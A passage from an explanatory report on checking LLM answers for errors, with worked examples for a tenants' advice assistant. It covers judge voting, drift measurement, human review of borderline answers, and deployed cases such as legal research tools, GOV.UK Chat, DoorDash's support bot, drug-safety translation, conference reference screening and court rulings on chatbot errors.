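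*RADE* (2026) measures drift as the share of requests for which two versions of a system choose a different type of outcome, such as answering or abstaining. The charity needs to compare this share with the normal variation between runs of the same version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which such runs differed by 2.8% and 7.0%. If two runs of the charity's old check disagree on 10 of the 200 answers, but the old and new checks disagree on 24, the new version has probably changed some verdicts.

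Staff should read those 24 answers even if overall accuracy is the same, because the new check may have corrected 12 verdicts and made 12 correct ones wrong, perhaps all about lodgers. When testing the whole assistant, they should also compare the answers themselves. A change from "21 days" to "30 days" wouldn't count as drift in *RADE*'s measure, because the system answered both times.

### Sending borderline cases to a person

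The charity could use two thresholds instead of one. For example, the application could pass answers that score above 0.75, block those below 0.25, and send the rest to an adviser. A small change in a score near 0.5 would then no longer determine whether the tenant gets the answer.

Pinneri and Louizos's results partly support this approach. Fewer than 1% of responses that scored 0.75 or more had a paraphrase with the opposite verdict, so a middle band would have covered most of the instability among high scores. It would have missed the instability among low scores, and the guardrail might block some good answers because of their wording. The charity should therefore choose the band from its own test results and have an adviser read a sample of the answers outside it.

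When a judge returns only "pass" or "fail", the charity could run it twice and send an answer to an adviser if the verdicts differ. With a 5% flip rate, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 500 of 10,000 answers a year would go to an adviser, or about two each working day. But two runs won't identify every borderline answer. If the judge accepts an answer 70% of the time, both runs will accept it 49% of the time.

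### What voting can and can't fix

The application can also run the judge several times and use the majority verdict. The table shows the effect on an answer that the judge accepts 70% of the time, assuming the runs are independent.

| Runs per vote | Chance that the vote accepts the answer | Chance that two votes disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 42% |
| 3 | 78% | 34% |
| 5 | 84% | 27% |
| 11 | 92% | 14% |

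In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time on average. Matching it 95% of the time took 11 runs, and the closest comparisons needed more. Running the judge 11 times on every claim would be expensive, so it makes sense to use voting only for scores near the threshold. The charity must also fix the number of runs in advance, because rerunning the check until an answer passes would give wrong answers more chances to get through, as repeated retries do.

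Voting makes the verdict more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If the answer in the table is correct, using 11 runs reduces the chance of a false rejection from 30% to 8%. If the answer is wrong, it raises the chance of a false acceptance from 70% to 92%. Adding runs makes the vote more likely to match the judge's usual verdict, which reduces random variation but also reinforces any bias the runs share.

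Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly consistent but had a position bias. Both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves. But when the researchers showed them each pair of answers in both orders, their choices between first and second position differed from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points. Repeating the comparison in the same order would have repeated the bias. Accepting a winner only if it wins in both orders would prevent position alone from deciding the result.

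## What has happened in deployed systems?

Deployed systems still give wrong answers despite their guardrails. People usually make the final decision where an error would be most serious. Operators publish some results, but rarely the figures that would show how much their guardrails contribute.

### Legal research tools

The best independent evidence concerns the AI assistants that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the market leaders in legal research, built on their databases. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these RAG systems between March and May 2024. They wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick questions the tools were known to get wrong. They scored every response themselves.

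A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. It counted as incomplete if it refused, missed the point or gave facts without citations. A fourth reader rescored 48 responses without seeing the first scores and agreed on 85.4% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
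|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | 47–50% |

*The last column follows from the others.*

Across all questions, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI. But it often had no source for an answer, because it draws only on articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. Its complete answers were wrong about half the time.

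A citation lookup would have missed many of the errors because the cited cases were real. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court decided. Lexis+ AI described an older ruling as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes LexisNexis's advertisement for "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" and its later clarification that it had promised only that the linked citations were free of hallucination, not perfection. That promise means the cited cases exist, but most of a lawyer's risk is that a case doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

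Outsiders can't tell which checks failed because the companies don't disclose how their tools work. Thomson Reuters mentioned "checks and balances" without describing them. Its tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist, an error that a text search of the rules would have caught.

The error rates are old, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests had found fewer hallucinations, but it didn't publish the results. Some of the questions deliberately contained a false premise, but these didn't inflate the error rates, since the tools were most accurate on them and less accurate on questions typical of lawyers' work.

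In a newer test in July 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI put 200 questions to four tools and a group of lawyers. All four tools, including ChatGPT, which wasn't built for legal work, outscored the lawyers, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters chose not to take part, and that a third company, vLex, withdrew before publication. Accuracy made up only half of the score. The other criteria were citations and ease of understanding, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so the scores can't be compared with Magesh and colleagues' hallucination rates.

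### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is the large deployment most like the tenants' assistant. It answers questions using the British government's published guidance and has been open to all users of the GOV.UK app since 26 March 2026.

Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the system handles a message. One guardrail blocks inappropriate questions before generation. A model sorts the remaining messages by intent, so that the system can treat greetings, requests for advice and questions about guidance differently. A search then favours current, authoritative pages, and an Anthropic Claude model writes an answer with citations in a fixed JSON format. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the user gets a partial answer. A second guardrail validates the response before the user sees it.

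The team doesn't explain what the second guardrail tests, so it's unclear whether that guardrail compares each claim with its source. The team credits the prompt and the structured format, rather than a guardrail, with preventing invented links.

GOV.UK Chat has improved considerably since its first pilot. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported a few hallucinations and accuracy that was too low for a government site. The team added guardrails before the next pilot, according to its *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two later pilots, in which more than 10,000 people asked roughly 26,000 questions. Accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. The team had also set it up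 to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous, but published no earlier answer rate to show how much this helped.

If the 90% refers to the questions the system answered, then out of 100 questions within its scope, 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. "Inaccurate" is a strict label here, often applied to answers that covered only part of the question, which Magesh and colleagues might have called incomplete.

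Subject experts and automated tools did the scoring, but the team doesn't report how much each did or how often they agreed. A minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also mentions "independent evaluation", but the published accuracy figures are the team's own.

User surveys are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. In the app pilot, 73% of respondents found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. In 2023, when the answers were less accurate, the figures were similar, at nearly 70% and just under 65%. Only 45 people responded to the pilot survey, so each of its figures has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points.

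Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in the first seven weeks after the release, and that performance matched the pilot. In the app pilot, the team reviewed 1,338 questions within the assistant's scope, about half of those asked. If half of the 15,000 were also within scope, around 660 answers would have been inaccurate or incomplete at the pilot's error rate. Staff did not see answers before users did, but monitoring flags possible problems for people to review afterwards. The app also tells users to check the linked guidance, though few readers of cited answers do. The team hopes to hand some conversations over to government advisers.

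During the pilots, the team recorded 508 attempts to trick the assistant into a harmful response and reported that the guardrails stopped them all. There is no similar count for unsupported answers.

The checks also affect speed. An answer took 10.7 seconds on average. Streaming tested well with users, but the team would have to redesign some of its guardrails before adopting it.

### DoorDash's support assistant

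*Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant at DoorDash, an American delivery company, that answers drivers' questions from the company's help articles. Without checks, the assistant sometimes gave outdated information about DoorDash, which the model had probably picked up from public forums during training. When a check fails, DoorDash can pass the conversation to a person.

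The team first tried a more sophisticated guardrail, but it was too slow and expensive. The replacement has two layers. A cheap program measures how similar the response is to passages in the relevant article. If the similarity is too low, an LLM judge reads the response, the article and the conversation, and decides whether the response is grounded, coherent and within company policy. The system can generate another response when one fails, but this adds delay, so the team recommends passing the conversation to a human agent.

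The judge apparently receives only responses that the similarity check has flagged, so a response is blocked only if both layers flag it. By contrast, in the checks in series described earlier, either check can stop an answer. Suppose each layer catches 90% of faulty responses and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and that the two layers' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Faulty responses caught | Good responses blocked |
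|---|---|---|
| Either layer can block | 99% | 9.75% |
| Both layers must object | 81% | 0.25% |

DoorDash's design saves money and avoids rejecting good answers, but the judge can't catch errors that pass the similarity check, such as a wrong number in an otherwise matching sentence.

Jia and colleagues report that the guardrail reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. If the guardrail did this alone, the similarity check must have flagged at least 90% of the hallucinations. That is surprisingly good for a method that has trouble with subtle errors. The hallucinations may have been easy to detect, since the team describes them as responses unrelated or only partly related to the articles. A strict threshold could also explain the result, but then the judge would have had to evaluate many more responses. The company doesn't publish the hallucination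 rate before or after, the share of good responses blocked, or how many conversations went to an agent.

In January 2026 DoorDash reported another 90% reduction in hallucinations, without a new guardrail. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* that the support chatbot was misreading fields and suggesting policies that didn't exist because its prompt contained too many raw records. They replaced the records with a structured summary of the case and tried dozens of versions of it on simulated customers. They counted the hallucinations with an LLM judge, which they had adjusted until it matched human labels closely enough.

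Improving the model's input avoids the main drawback of a guardrail, which is that it blocks some good answers. The size of the improvement is less certain. The team chose the new summary partly because it scored well with this judge, then used the same evaluations to confirm the result in live traffic. Both measurements would miss any error the judge can't recognize. Warne and colleagues don't publish the judge's precision or the share of errors it catches.

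Multiplying the two reductions doesn't establish that 99% of the original hallucinations are gone, because the systems had changed between the two reports and the teams may have counted different things.

### Drug-safety reports

Some errors are serious enough to justify their own check. Hospitals, doctors and patients report suspected side effects to drug companies, which must process the reports in many languages. Hakim, Painter and colleagues trained a model to turn Japanese reports into English accounts and built three guardrails around it (*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, 2024). They used real reports from the drug company GSK, which funded the work and employed several of the team. The system was a proof of concept and never handled live reports.

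The model's output needed checking, since experts found errors in drug names in 59% of 210 translations and errors in side effects in 66%. The model was small and today's models would easily outperform it, but the guardrail results are still useful.

The first guardrail checks whether a document is a side-effect report by comparing its embedding with those of known reports. The researchers tested it on 25 unsuitable texts, including Wikipedia articles and fake reports. Given one of these and a real report, it would rate the unsuitable text as more unusual about 80% of the time.

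The second compares the drug names in the Japanese original and the English translation. A program looks up every name, treats brand and generic names as equivalent, and raises an alarm if a drug appears in only one text. Flagged cases go to further processing or to a person. Hakim and colleagues wanted to rule out invented drug names completely, even where a person would review the text, because a reviewer might correct a name but later remember the wrong one.

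In 20 randomly chosen cases, this check caught every drug name that the model had invented. But it can't recognize a misspelled name, because the misspelling isn't in the dictionary. If the translation also spells the drug correctly somewhere else, the check doesn't flag the error. The same method worked less well for side effects, leaving many terms unmatched even in the existing human translations, probably because people describe side effects in ordinary words that don't match the dictionary's. A system that stopped every translation with an unmatched term would send many good translations to reviewers.

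The third guardrail highlights words the model was uncertain about, so that reviewers can check them first. But the model was, on average, more uncertain about translations that the experts judged clinically accurate than about inaccurate ones, so reviewers who began with the least certain translations would have started with the better ones. The researchers suggest that the model was too confident about the cases it got wrong.

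### Screening references at conferences

Two large AI conferences used automated reference checks in 2026, and people confirmed the results. These systems check manuscripts rather than chatbots' answers, although chatbots probably wrote many of the false references.

ICLR, a machine learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions. A program extracted the references from each submission and looked for them in several databases and on the web. It had a "significant false positive rate" and flagged, for example, real papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated into English. Senior reviewers therefore examined the flagged references, and the conference's program chairs then rechecked them all. At least three people reviewed each flagged submission. The chairs rejected every submission with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal.

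ICLR rejected 779 papers (4% of submissions) without full review, but that total includes papers rejected for other violations. It didn't publish the number of papers flagged, so readers can't calculate how often the program's flags were correct. People checked only the flagged references, so it's also unknown how many false ones the program missed.

The commercial checker GPTZero scanned 300 ICLR submissions and published 50 that each had at least one reference a person had confirmed was invented. At that rate, over 3,000 of all ICLR submissions would have had one. But the results are hard to interpret because the company predicted only that it would find hundreds in the coming days, and it may not have chosen the 300 at random.

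ACL, a language technology conference, ran its automated check much later, on the final versions of accepted papers. Reviewers had already found many invented references during peer review, and the organizers had rejected those papers. Experts confirmed each reference the system flagged, and the check found over 100 more papers with references that didn't exist. The organizers withdrew those acceptances and later decided that the authors would have to resubmit in the normal way.

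Those papers had passed human review, so the program caught faults that reviewers had missed. Reviewers had missed such faults before. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three natural language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences.

EMNLP arranged to use GPTZero's software to check every reference at submission in 2026. GPTZero announced that senior committee members would verify each flag, and that one unverifiable reference could lead to rejection and bar the authors from submitting that year and the next. Human verification is essential with these penalties, because in Shi and colleagues' tests an earlier version of the checker flagged 47% of the correct references in real papers.

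### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died. It replied that a passenger could claim the discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

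A tribunal in British Columbia found that an airline had negligently misrepresented its policy through its website chatbot, and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another.

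Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have used a language model, and the decision doesn't establish whether any guardrail was present. Its answer cited a real source that contradicted the claim, a familiar error that a support check could have caught. By the tribunal's reasoning, if the housing charity's assistant told a tenant "30 days", a link to the deposits page wouldn't excuse the charity, though other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision.

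A professional who passes on a model's output may be held responsible for it. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product, to draft two briefs. The briefs attributed three quotations to real legal sources that did not contain them. They also misstated the outcome of one case and the reasoning of another. The lawyer had worked on the first draft for six hours without properly checking it.

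The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They removed the lawyer from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. It didn't excuse him that the cited sources were real or that the software came from a trusted supplier. The court cited Magesh and colleagues' study on the second point.

The opinion covers only the lawyer's conduct, not Thomson Reuters' liability, and it doesn't describe any guardrails in CoCounsel. A program that searched each source for the quoted words would have caught all three false quotations, but catching the misstatements of case law would have required reading the cases.

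ICLR applies the same principle to authors, who are responsible for anything that a model writes in their papers.

### Comparing the cases

| System | Who measured it | Published result | Figures not published | When people step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research tools, 2024 | Outside researchers | 17–33% of responses hallucinated | Which checks ran, and what they stopped | The lawyer checks the answer |
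| GOV.UK Chat | The team that built it | 90% accurate, 88% of questions in scope answered | Unsupported answers stopped, good answers blocked | After the answer, in reviews |
| DoorDash, 2024 | The company | 90% fewer hallucinations | Starting rate, good answers blocked | When a response fails the checks |
| Drug-safety reports | GSK and academic researchers | All invented drug names caught in 20 cases | Results in live use | When drug names don't match |
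| ICLR 2026 | The conference | "Significant" false positive rate | Papers flagged, false references missed | For every flagged paper |

The simpler checks had the clearest successes. Programs that compared names or references with a list found invented drugs and papers, including references that peer reviewers had missed. These programs can't detect misrepresentations of real sources, which made up most of the errors that reached lawyers and Air Canada's customer.

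How much of the work people did depended largely on the time available. A conference can take weeks over a flagged paper, and authors lose a publication if their paper is wrongly rejected. GOV.UK Chat has about ten seconds to answer, so people can review its answers only afterwards. DoorDash is in between, because a human agent can take over a live conversation. None of the operators reports how many hours people spent on this work, although ICLR's checks must have taken many.

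The percentages are hard to compare. GOV.UK Chat's 90% is the share of accurate answers, while DoorDash's is a relative reduction, which could mean a fall from 20% to 2% or from 2% to 0.2%. Definitions also differ. Lexis+ AI's accuracy was 65% if incomplete answers count as inaccurate, as they often do for GOV.UK Chat, but legal research questions are probably harder than most questions about government guidance.

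Companies also have little reason to publish how many good answers their guardrails block, since that count, unlike a fall in hallucinations, is not good publicity. Without it, readers can't tell whether a guardrail catches errors precisely or simply blocks a lot. DoorDash could find out for its own system by running the guardrail on a random sample of test conversations, logging what it would block without blocking it, and having people label every response.
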